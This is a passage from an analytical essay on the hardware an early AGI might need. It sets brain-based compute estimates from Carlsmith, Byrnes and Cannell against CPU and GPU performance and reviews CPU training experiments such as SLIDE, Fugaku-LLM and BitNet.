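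Results about how running time grows with input size may not apply at the sizes an AI meets in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new 3-SAT algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. A proof that P equals NC might be equally useless in practice. But the same doubt weakens the argument for serial hardware. Extra processors can't in general reduce a problem outside NC to a few hundred steps, but they might still cut some such problems from a million steps to a thousand, which would be plenty for most purposes.

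Hardness in this sense also concerns the worst case. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may handle most instances that come up in practice, and that much of machine learning is finding shortcuts. An approximate answer may also be enough. Predicting the position of every particle in a room is serial, but describing the room by its temperature and pressure doesn't require tracking any particles.

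Approximation doesn't always help, however. Liu and colleagues construct a decision problem in which an agent first chooses between two logic circuits and then picks gates from the one it chose. If every gate it picked outputs 1, its reward is the depth of the deepest gate picked, and otherwise it gets nothing. Assuming that P differs from NC, no parallel algorithm can guarantee even a thousandth of the best possible reward in every version of this problem. The problem is artificial, and Liu and colleagues suggest several ways round the result. A user might tolerate rare but bad failures, or a developer might do the serial computation once, during learning, and compress what the system has learned into a policy that runs in parallel.

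That last option would move the serial work from running an AGI to training it, where the theory is of little help. Liu and colleagues tried to extend their results to training and failed. The best evidence on training still comes from measurements of batch size, which show a serial part that grows as training runs get longer.

### Which chip a long chain of steps favours

Liu and colleagues recommend processors with high clock rates that lose less time moving data. In an appendix, they pair serial work with CPUs and parallel work with GPUs, but their example is the Cerebras CS-3, an AI accelerator. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, which other manufacturers would cut into many chips, so it can keep a lot of fast memory next to the arithmetic units.

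An accelerator can be the right choice for serial work because each step in a long chain may contain many independent operations. In Rule 110, a row of 64 cells fits in one CPU register and a handful of simple instructions updates all of it, so a single core could compute several hundred million rows per second. A GPU would be slower, because almost all of its thousands of arithmetic units would be idle and each of its threads is slower than a CPU core. With a row of a billion cells, the chain is just as long, but each step contains a billion independent updates, so the GPU is much faster.

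Language models are like the billion-cell row, because each token in a chain of thought requires multiplying by billions of weights. At the speeds given earlier for a 200-billion-parameter model, 32,768 tokens of reasoning would take five and a half minutes on 32 TPUs and nine hours on an Intel server. The TPUs shorten each step by dividing the reading of the weights among 32 chips, but the number of steps stays the same. Long reasoning helps CPUs in one respect, because it shifts work from prefill to decode, where they are less far behind.

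An agent could also handle narrow serial work by writing a short program and running it on a CPU. The program would compute a million rows of 64 cells in milliseconds, whereas the 32 TPUs would need about a week if the agent wrote out the rows itself at one cell per token. This is another reason to expect CPUs next to the accelerators in an AGI system.

Training could become more serial. In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* (2024), the writer Gwern Branwen asks what would then happen to companies that have spent tens of billions of dollars on GPU clusters. The change might come from an optimiser that learns more from each example but is hard to split across machines, from a return to recurrent networks, or from training on one carefully chosen example at a time. In such a run, a developer might be able to use only a few dozen GPUs, or perhaps a hundred, because adding more would only add delay.

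Branwen doesn't expect CPUs to benefit much. They are fast at serial tasks, but he considers them far too general-purpose for a job that still consists of running a neural network. He thinks they might come back if networks became extremely sparse, with only scattered connections active at any time, and also changed radically in other ways. Otherwise, he sees the ideal machine as a single chip that runs one model's forward and backward passes as fast as possible, and Cerebras's chip is the closest he can find.

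In Branwen's example, such a chip takes 1 millisecond per training step and an Nvidia B200 GPU takes 50. A run that lasts half a year on the fast chip would last 25 years on the GPU, so whoever owned the fast chips would have no competition. The half-year run would take about 16 billion steps, whereas Branwen puts current training at hundreds of thousands. The factor of 50 is hypothetical, and his evidence for it is weak. Cerebras's marketing material lists about 2,000 microseconds per iteration for solving linear equations on a CPU cluster and 28 on its own chip. Branwen derives a speedup of "more than 200" from these figures, but they give a factor of 71. He also cites a benchmark in which a Llama model ran 20 times faster on Cerebras hardware than on H100s, but it measured inference, not training.

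Even if Branwen is right about training, a company could run the finished model on its existing GPUs. He gives the serial scenario a probability below 25%. He thinks AGI will more likely come from very large GPU data centres, a shift towards search (which usually splits well across many machines), or both.

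## Estimates from the brain: how small a computer could be enough

The arguments about serial and parallel work do not establish how much computation intelligence takes in total. If the total is small enough, an ordinary CPU could do all of it, whether or not the work is parallel. Most of the evidence about the total comes from the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts.

The most thorough estimate is by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain at any cognitive task, given the right software. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warns that the way he found his experts probably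 favoured people sympathetic to low figures. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* also puts the brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and notes that this is roughly the speed of a single H100 GPU.

In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith explains such a figure by imagining someone who wants to build a brick bridge but knows of only one bridge, made of steel. By working out how many bricks would do the job of that steel, the builder might learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, though a better design might need far fewer. Carlsmith is likewise looking for an amount of computation that would be enough, which may be well above the minimum.

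### Counting spikes

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the cost of modelling the brain's cells in just enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. Neurons communicate by electrical pulses called spikes, which travel along a fibre and reach other neurons at junctions called synapses. A process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals that the cell sends. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. The calculation goes as follows:

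1. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. A neuron fires on average 0.1 to 1 times per second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second.
3. Modelling the effect of one arriving spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP. A simple model needs about one, and the rest is a margin for complications. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
4. Each neuron also has to "decide" whether to fire. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which again comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ for the whole brain.

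He expects learning to fit within the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow, but calls it a significant source of uncertainty. The brain also signals in other ways, such as through local electric fields and chemicals that spread between cells. He assumes these add little to the total because each is slower, less precise, less common or less clearly relevant than ordinary spikes.

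The estimate can change by several orders of magnitude depending on what is counted. A computer engineer who commented on Byrnes's post assumed that a chip would update every connection a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike had arrived. With 68 billion neurons and 1,000 connections each, that is 6.8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 1,000 to 10,000 times more than if only spikes are counted. One very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron would imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a system might not need to model each one. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower estimate more convincing.

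### Three other methods

The functional method measures the computing needed to do the job of one part of the brain, choosing a job computers can already do, and scales that figure up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied it to the retina in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). A robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seemed to make a million such detections ten times a second, which comes to 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

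Carlsmith objects that the retina does much more than this, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output in more detail need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. But those networks may use far more computation than the retina's tasks require.

Carlsmith also makes an estimate from the visual cortex. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second, a rate at which people can recognise them. His middle case assumes that fully matching people at this task would take 100 times as much, and that the brain uses 0.01 to 0.1% of its capacity for it. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith calls some of these inputs "very made-up", and his low and high cases range from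 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The limit method starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a physical minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit of information. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the true requirement is far lower, though the limit isn't strict for the brain, which may not erase bits the way ordinary arithmetic does.

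The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. Carlsmith reports two attempts, neither of which he has checked. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, judged that the brain's communication is no better than that of an Nvidia V100, a GPU with about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers and got 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The two results are at least a hundredfold apart, so this method does little to narrow the range of estimates.

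### Byrnes's lower figure

Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, starts from the mechanistic method and lowers almost every number in it. He thinks 10¹⁴ is a much better guess than 10¹⁵ for the number of synapses, because the larger figure seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and from assuming that every neuron has as many connections as the large cells of the cortex. He also prefers the lower firing rate, and estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes reach synapses each second.

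He then allows only one FLOP per spike. In one model that he finds plausible, a neuron responds when all the synapses in any one of its small clusters of neighbouring synapses receive spikes at the same moment. Computing this requires a few ANDs and ORs, which take less computation than arithmetic on decimal numbers. The result is at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about what an RTX 4090 can do (8.3 × 10¹³).

Byrnes considers this a very conservative upper limit because it still assumes that a computer would imitate neurons. He compares this to multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor, which would take thousands of times more work than multiplying them directly. Engineers who understood the brain's learning method could likewise program it directly. He suggests that this might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100, but acknowledges that he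 doesn't justify the number.

In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to reproduce it perfectly had trouble doing so in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, while less exact emulators had run well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Exact imitation therefore took far more computing power, but even the less exact emulators needed a processor about eight times as fast as the original.

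Brains may also be poorly suited to the work people want from AGI. Byrnes quotes Christiano's observation that a program with a network much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any human. Evolution had almost no time to adapt human brains to science, so a system designed for science might need less computation than a brain does. Christiano thinks science makes better use of the brain than chess does, and that nobody knows how much better.

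These arguments are the main basis for Byrnes's 75% confidence that an RTX 4090 gaming PC would be enough. He is 85% confident that a high-end gaming PC from 2033 could run a human-level AGI at a fifth of human speed or better. Both forecasts are about running, not training, a von Neumann-level AI roughly three years after the method becomes widely known. Others using the same approach get much higher figures. David Dalrymple, whom Carlsmith also consulted, argued for 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, for a total of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

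### How much a mind has to remember

A computer also has to store what the AI knows and read it fast enough. Carlsmith assumes that memory is adequate and leaves it out of his figures, but he gives an example where it fell far short. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths for a simulated brain, so his program had to regenerate the brain's wiring at every time step.

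Byrnes originally estimated that an adult's knowledge takes up about 10 gigabytes or less. He guessed that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, could be shrunk to 100 gigabytes and still contain 100 times as much language and general knowledge as one person, which leaves one gigabyte per person. The areas of the cortex that store this kind of knowledge make up perhaps a tenth of it, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. Learning 100 bits every second for 25 years would give the same total. The brain would then be using about a thousand synapses for each bit. Byrnes explains that synapses also do calculations, and that the brain may need the same fact in many calculations at once.

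In June 2024 Byrnes corrected his estimate of how much information a person's memory holds, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text alone might come to 3 gigabytes. Byrnes now feels more comfortable saying the total is under about 100 gigabytes.

He says this makes little difference to his conclusion, but it does reduce the margin. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and can read about 1,000 gigabytes per second. It could hold 10 gigabytes of knowledge and go through all of it 100 times a second, but 100 gigabytes would not fit on the card. Byrnes replies that people use only a small part of their memory at any moment, which is why they sometimes need a reminder before they notice a connection. If he is right, most of the knowledge could stay in slower storage.

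CPUs have an advantage here because they can use large amounts of ordinary memory. The Intel server that Venieri and colleagues tested had two terabytes of memory, 20 times the amount needed to store 100 gigabytes. At its measured 409 gigabytes per second, it could read all 100 gigabytes about four times a second.

### The same figures on a CPU

A 16-core desktop CPU that does a multiplication and an addition on each of 128 numbers, four billion times a second, reaches about 10¹² FLOP/s. Dividing this by the FLOP/s that an AGI would need to match a person's speed gives the AGI's speed on this CPU as a multiple of a person's. The table shows the result for the CPU and the RTX 4090 if both always run at full speed and never wait for memory.

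| FLOP/s needed | Basis | Desktop CPU | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | Byrnes's figure, less the full factor of 100 | Human speed | 83 times human speed |
| 10¹³ | Low end of Carlsmith's range | 1/10 | 8 times human speed |
| 10¹⁴ | Byrnes's upper limit | 1/100 | 4/5 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's best guess | 1/1,000 | 1/12 |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of Carlsmith's range | 1/100,000 | 1/1,200 |

At a hundredth of human speed, the desktop would take 33 days to do eight hours of human work. At a thousandth, it would take 11 months. In his 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity*, the writer Vernor Vinge called it a "far-fetched possibility" that people would build a human equivalent on weaker hardware and accept that it thought slowly.

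The desktop is 100 times too slow to reach human speed by Byrnes's estimate of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and 1,000 times too slow by Carlsmith's of 10¹⁵. Programming the brain's method directly would close the first gap if it saves as much as Byrnes guesses. The other savings are smaller. Leaving out functions such as smell might halve the work, and accepting a fifth of human speed, as Byrnes does for 2033, would cut the requirement by another factor of five. Together, these two savings would still leave the desktop 10 times too slow by Byrnes's estimate and 100 times too slow by Carlsmith's.

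Better algorithms could close the gap over time. Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed an OpenAI analysis that found a 44-fold improvement over seven years in the efficiency of training image classifiers. If the computation needed to run an AGI fell at the same rate, a hundredfold gap would take about eight and a half years to close and a thousandfold gap nearly 13. An AGI that began on accelerators could then move to desktop CPUs about a decade later, which would be too late to count as early AGI.

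Server CPUs do better. Lin and colleagues' comparison with the H100 implies that an Intel server CPU can reach about 4 to 11 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. If an AGI needed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run at human speed, this CPU could run it at 40 to 110% of that speed without any of the discounts. If it needed 10¹⁵, the CPU would be about nine to 25 times too slow. A large CPU cluster has far more computing power than either estimate requires. Carlsmith compares the brain with Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost around $1 billion and reaches about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s using nearly 159,000 ARM processors and no GPUs.

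For comparison, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a leading language model used 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP per token when the H100 was Nvidia's latest AI chip. If arithmetic were the only limit, a desktop CPU could produce one to ten tokens per second from such a model, though reading the model's weights would usually slow it down.

### Cannell's objections

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the efficiency of the brain, agrees that about 10¹⁴ spikes per second is a good estimate, but denies that a GPU rated at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could therefore do the brain's work. A GPU reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies dense matrices, those with few zeros. Most pairs of neurons are not connected, so a matrix that represented the cortex would consist mostly of zeros. Cannell estimates that it would need at least 10¹⁵ entries and that a GPU would have to process all of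 them 100 times a second, which comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

Memory bandwidth is the other problem. A GPU running a single mind uses each connection strength once and then has to fetch the next, as it does when running a language model for one user. At about one byte per operation, 10¹⁴ operations per second require reading 10¹⁴ bytes per second. An RTX 4090 can read 10¹² bytes per second, so Cannell concludes that one mind would need 100 of them.

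Both objections make it less likely that a gaming PC would be enough, but the second also narrows the gap between CPUs and GPUs. Cannell points out that a GPU in 2022 could do about 1,000 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte, while for much of their history CPUs could do only about one. A current desktop CPU can read roughly 10¹¹ bytes per second. It is about 80 times slower than an RTX 4090 at arithmetic but only about ten times slower at reading memory. If memory speed is the limit, one mind would take 100 RTX 4090s, about 250 of the Intel servers or 1,000 desktops. These numbers hold only if every machine reads at full speed, which is unlikely when the data is scattered across memory, as it would be in a copy of the brain's wiring.

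Byrnes replies that nobody has to copy the brain's wiring. The cortex contains groups of about 100 closely connected neurons, and a programmer might replace a whole group with one short function that does the same job. A chip could also identify the active neurons by number instead of working through a huge grid. He adds that neurons are so slow that the brain can hardly use any method that takes more than a few steps in sequence, a restriction chips don't have. This matters for CPUs because some of the brain's parallelism may only be a way of coping with slow parts. *The Dimensionality Gap* (2026) presents the mismatch between the brain and conventional chips as a barrier to AGI, but if Byrnes is right, the mismatch matters only to people who try to imitate the brain closely.

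Cannell also objects that Byrnes can't assume both a small memory and little computation. A computer may have to use every parameter in a highly compressed store of information to answer one question, whereas it can find the answer almost directly in a larger, well-organised store. Cannell thinks the brain uses the larger kind, and that compressing its contents into 10 gigabytes would greatly increase the computation needed.

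Byrnes tests this against GPT-3. If the brain's bulky storage saved computation, the brain should get more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does. He estimates that one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3 take 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP in total. The tenth of the cortex that does similar work would use 3 × 10¹² FLOP in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought, so GPT-3 appears to be ten times more efficient. Cannell instead got 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP for the brain and 8 × 10¹¹ for GPT-3. Nobody knows how many passes through GPT-3 equal one human thought, so a difference of this size can't settle the argument. Byrnes still lowered his probabilities a little after reading Cannell's criticism.

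### Training an AGI on a brain's budget

Cannell also argues that training an AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs, because of memory rather than arithmetic. His argument depends on how many connections a system must keep while it learns. In his 2024 update, Byrnes partly agreed. A learning system may have to track a vast number of possible explanations, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence for one of them builds up, and it would then need far more storage than its useful knowledge takes up. He still expects this to matter less than 1% of the time once the system is running. Since then, engineers have found ways to train large models with less GPU memory. Gwern Branwen's *'AI hardware' directory* lists *MegaTrain*, a 2026 paper on training language models with more than 100 billion parameters on a single GPU. However, even when a model fits into memory, training it on one GPU can still take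 far too long.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming GPU would be enough to train a human-level AGI from scratch, which is even more optimistic than his 2023 view. He had noted earlier that raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has put the corresponding ratio for AI at several hundred million.

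Even with the ratio of 20, training would be hard on a desktop CPU. Twenty years of experience at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would take 24 years on an RTX 4090 and 2,000 years on a desktop CPU. If the system needed only 10¹² FLOP/s, training would take three months on the GPU but still 20 years on the CPU. A developer could shorten this by using many CPUs if the learning could run in parallel. A person's education mostly can't be split up this way, because later lessons build on earlier ones.

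### A computer from 1982 and a forecast for 2075

Yudkowsky's claims about old computers concern the limits of what is possible. In the conversation with Ngo, he said a superintelligence could probably fit a human-level mind onto a 286, a chip from 1982, by which he meant a mind running at human speed. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human researchers eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though getting close might take them a hundred years or a thousand. Both are x86 machines without a GPU for general computing, so if he is right, AGI doesn't need parallel hardware in principle. But the first AGI wouldn't have the benefit of a century of improvements, so it could still need such hardware.

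Byrnes mentions a reader's objection that a 286 couldn't even see in real time. A simple filter that compares each pixel with its neighbours takes nine multiplications and nine additions per pixel, or about 180 clock cycles on a 286. At 12.5 megahertz, filtering one greyscale picture of 320 by 240 pixels (76,800 in all) would take 1.1 seconds, longer than a person needs to catch a ball. But a program doesn't have to examine every pixel, which weakens the objection. It could check one in 16, find the ball and then look only at the area around it, much as human eyes see sharply in just a small part of their field of view. The 286's 16-megabyte memory limit is harder to get around, at least for a system that needs to know a lot. In 2026 a hobbyist got a transformer running on a Commodore 64, a home computer as old as the 286, but the model had only 25,000 parameters.

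Forecasters on the site Metaculus expect AGI to need much more hardware than Byrnes does. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2019) opened a question there, *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, about how much computation such a system will need to think at about human speed. The question applies if, by 2075, someone has emulated a whole brain or built a machine that passes a strict version of the Turing test or matches human intelligence. In January 2023 the median forecast was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, for a system five years after the first demonstration. By November 2025 it had fallen to 9.9 × 10¹⁶, with 127 forecasters. About 100 H100s at full speed could supply that much computation. A desktop CPU would take more than a day to do one second of thinking.

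The forecasters disagree widely, so the median is not very informative by itself. When 122 people had answered, the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 3.6 × 10¹⁴ to 3.1 × 10¹⁹. Byrnes suspects that many forecasters assume no important new algorithms before AGI arrives. He also notes that the question sets a lower bar for AGI than he does. A very large language model might meet that bar by brute force and need far more hardware than a better-designed system that could do original science.

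### Whether the first builders will find the efficient method

The brain shows that an efficient method exists. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the method must be fairly simple, because its plan fits into the human genome and the same design has learned farming, physics and everything else. Yet nobody knows how it works, and decades of research costing billions of dollars haven't produced a working copy. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with around six layers, and neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what those layers do.

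Byrnes says a simple and valuable idea can stay hidden for a long time, and he compares the search to the hunt for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was still unproved when he wrote. He expects language models to help with the search only in the way earlier research tools have. A new learning method is also harder to check than a proof, because researchers must build it and test it at some scale to know whether it works.

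Yudkowsky rejects brain-based estimates even though he expects AGI to need little hardware. He points out that we know how much energy human bodies and AI systems use, and that the two amounts are almost unrelated. He sees no reason to expect computation to match any better, and thinks that anyone who knew how the first AGI worked would stop relying on the comparison. Ngo was not persuaded that more knowledge would always push people in that direction. When he studied how humans had overtaken chimpanzees, he became less inclined to agree with Yudkowsky about AI.

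This criticism is strongest against using the brain to predict what the first AGI will run on. Byrnes's own main doubt is that, even three years after AGI arrives, researchers will miss some important principle the brain uses and make up for it with much more computation. This is even more likely in the first year. If a company reaches AGI by enlarging today's language models, its hardware needs will depend on the size of those models, and the brain sets no upper limit on their size.

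## Experiments: training neural networks on CPUs and on GPUs

Google trained one of the best-known neural networks of the early 2010s entirely on CPUs. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes a network with a billion parameters, trained for three days on 16,000 cores across 1,000 machines. The network learned from 10 million unlabelled frames of YouTube videos by compressing and reconstructing each one. After training, one neuron distinguished faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Other neurons responded to cats and to human bodies.

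Google's software divided each copy of the network among 169 machines and ran five copies at once on different parts of the data. Separate servers held the current weights. Each copy fetched the weights, worked through 100 images and sent back its corrections without waiting for the other copies, so a slow machine held up only one of the five. Google had good reason to choose CPUs at the time, because the same software could train a modest speech network more than ten times as fast as a single GPU.

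According to Kobie (2021), in *NVIDIA and the battle for the future of AI chips*, Andrew Ng, who worked on the Google network, described it over breakfast to Bill Dally, now Nvidia's chief scientist, and Dally bet that a few GPUs could do the same work. Ng's group at Stanford and Bryan Catanzaro of Nvidia then built the GPU version, which Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) describe in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*. It used four gaming GPUs per server.

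| | Google | Three GPU servers | Sixteen GPU servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GPUs, 24 CPU cores | 64 GPUs, 128 CPU cores |
| Parameters | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Training time | 3 days | A couple of days | About 3 days |
| Best face neuron | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |

The Register (2013), citing Wired, reported that Google's machines cost about $1 million and the GPU cluster about $20,000. It gave the $20,000 as the cost of the 16-server version, but each server would then have cost $1,250, including four GPUs, two processors and a fast network card. The figure more likely refers to the three-server version.

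The ratio of 1,000 machines to three overstates the difference in speed between the chips. The 12 GPUs could do about 12 trillion operations per second, while Google's CPU cluster could do 80 trillion even if each core did only 5 billion. Google's cluster must therefore have spent much of its capacity on waiting, or on more passes over the data. Coates and colleagues bought much faster network links, because copying the parameters over ordinary Ethernet would have taken at least eight seconds, whereas a GPU could compute their gradient in milliseconds per image. Part of the GPUs' advantage also came from changing the neural network to fit the chip. Each neuron took input from only a small patch of the picture, which produced mostly empty matrices that the GPU handled inefficiently, and the first code ran at 300 billion operations per second on each GPU. Once the researchers arranged the neurons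 in blocks that shared a patch, each GPU could do ordinary dense multiplications, at 700 to 900 billion operations per second.

### SLIDE: a CPU program that beat a GPU

What if someone fitted the network to a CPU instead? Chen, Medini and colleagues (2019), in *SLIDE*, tried this at Rice University and Intel. In a very wide layer, only a few neurons produce a large output for any given input, and computing the others is mostly wasted work. The difficulty is knowing which few matter without computing them all. SLIDE keeps an index for this, built with locality-sensitive hashing, a method that tends to give similar items the same code:

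1. The program draws random vectors whose entries are +1, 0 or −1. It combines each neuron's weights with such a vector and notes only whether the total is positive or negative. Nine of these signs make a code, and the neuron's number goes into the bucket with that code. In one of the experiments the program kept 50 such tables, each with different random vectors.
2. An input gets its codes in the same way. The program opens the matching bucket in one table, then in another, until it has found enough neurons.
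3. It computes those neurons, treats all the others as zero, and later corrects only the weights of the neurons it used.
4. Since training changes the weights, the program refiles the neurons, first after 50 batches and then less and less often.

Suppose a neuron's weights point about 18 degrees away from the input. The two agree on each sign about 90% of the time, so all nine signs match about 39% of the time (0.9⁹). An unrelated neuron agrees on each sign half the time, so all nine match only 0.2% of the time (0.5⁹). Neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the input have large outputs, so the buckets mostly return the neurons that are worth computing.

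This kind of work suits a CPU. Each example needs its own handful of neurons, scattered through memory, so the batch is no longer one big dense multiplication. The branching would slow a GPU much more than a CPU, whose large caches also help with scattered reads. SLIDE runs each example in a separate thread, and the threads update the shared weights without waiting for one another. This does little harm because two examples rarely use the same neurons. With 32 threads, SLIDE kept the cores 85% busy, compared with 32% for TensorFlow, Google's standard AI software, on the same processors.

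Chen and colleagues tested SLIDE on two public datasets. Delicious-200K has 205,443 possible labels for web bookmarks, and Amazon-670K has 670,091 products to recommend. The networks had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and an output for every label or product, so more than 99% of the computation was in the last layer. SLIDE computed about 1,000 outputs per example for Delicious and 3,000 for Amazon, less than 0.5% of the total in both cases. On 44 Intel cores, it reached any given accuracy 1.8 times as fast as TensorFlow on an Nvidia V100 for Delicious, and 2.7 times as fast for Amazon. Better use of the cache raised the Amazon speedup to 3.5 times. On the Amazon data, eight cores were enough to match the GPU.

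The result seems sound, but the task was close to the worst case for a GPU. An average Delicious example had about 75 non-zero inputs out of 782,585. With TensorFlow on both chips, the V100 was only about three times as fast as the CPU, whereas Nvidia advertised a 32-fold advantage in training, according to All About Circuits. The network was also shallow, and only its last layer used hashing. A large language model has one somewhat similar layer, which selects the next token from a long list, but most of its computation happens in dozens of much narrower layers. Mixture-of-experts models get part of the same saving on accelerators. They skip whole blocks of parameters instead of single neurons, so the remaining computation is still dense multiplication, much as it was with the blocks that Coates and colleagues used.

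Chen and colleagues compared a sparse method on a general-purpose chip with a dense method on a chip built for dense work. They didn't test the sparse method on a chip built for sparse work, which might well have beaten both. It is hard to say how much such a chip would gain, because specialised chips gain most by hard-wiring a fixed sequence of operations, and hashing involves a lot of branching and unpredictable memory reads. Some cryptocurrency designers deliberately chose calculations of this kind to keep specialised chips out, and the best chips for those calculations are reportedly only about three times faster than ordinary hardware. But a developer with billions of dollars to spend on one algorithm would probably pay for a threefold speedup.

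Later work made SLIDE faster without making it much more general. *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs* (2021) reports that vector units, shorter number formats and a better memory layout sped up training two to seven times on the same processors. Anshumali Shrivastava, one of SLIDE's inventors, co-founded ThirdAI to develop the approach, and the company raised $6 million. In September 2023, it announced BOLT2.5B, a language model with 2.5 billion parameters that it had trained only on CPUs (ThirdAI, 2023). However, the company compared BOLT2.5B with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

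Intel, which has more to gain from CPU training than almost anyone, has meanwhile switched to GPUs for large language models. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026), by Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, all at Intel, describes training on the Aurora supercomputer, whose GPUs consist of 127,488 units called tiles. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens using 3,072 tiles. With a 220-billion-parameter model, they went from 384 tiles to 12,288 and kept about 90% of the efficiency.

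### A language model from a CPU supercomputer

The best evidence that CPUs can train a useful language model is Fugaku-LLM, a 13-billion-parameter model released in May 2024 by a Japanese group that included Fujitsu and the research institute RIKEN. The Decoder notes that the group trained it on Fugaku, a supercomputer with only CPUs. According to Tokyo Tech, the group used 13,824 of Fugaku's processors and trained the model from scratch, instead of adapting a foreign one, on 380 billion tokens, about 60% of them Japanese. The university expected it to be stronger than other Japanese models, which is a lower standard than competing with the best in the world.

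Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so Fugaku-LLM took about 3 × 10²² FLOP. At their share of the speed Carlsmith gives for the whole machine, 13,824 processors would need ten days if they were never idle, and surely longer in practice. These aren't typical server CPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Fujitsu uses Fugaku supercomputer to train LLM* lists 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic among their features, and their main memory is the fast stacked kind that AI GPUs use.

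The run used only 8.7% of Fugaku. The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* (2024) suggests that the full machine could train a model of perhaps 150 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens, but this would take more than 11 times as long as the original run. Both numbers are 11.5 times the originals, so training would need about 130 times as much computation with only 11.5 times as much hardware.

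### Training without multiplication

Simplifying the arithmetic can also make neural networks easier to run on CPUs. InfoQ's *Microsoft Native 1-Bit LLM Could Bring Efficient genAI to Everyday CPUs* (2025) describes BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a model with 2 billion parameters whose weights are all −1, 0 or +1. Instead of multiplying each input by its weight, the computer can subtract the input, skip it or add it. If the inputs are 2, 1 and 3 and the weights are 1, 0 and −1, the output is 2 − 3 = −1. Microsoft reports that the model performs about as well as ordinary models of its size while using a fraction of the computing resources.

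Most of that benefit comes when running the finished model. Training makes tiny corrections to each weight, perhaps a thousandth at a time, which are too small to store in a weight that can only be −1, 0 or +1. Developers usually keep a more precise copy of each weight, correct that copy, and round it for every pass, so they still have to store precise numbers and compute precise gradients. A CPU also gains less from dropping multiplications than a purpose-built chip would, because arithmetic uses so little of a CPU's energy.

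Hobbyists have trained three-valued models on CPUs. *FlashLM v4 "Bolt"* learned from 10.6 million tokens of children's stories in two hours on two CPU threads. It has 4.3 million parameters, about 3,000 times fewer than Fugaku-LLM.

### MegaTrain: one GPU and a lot of CPU memory

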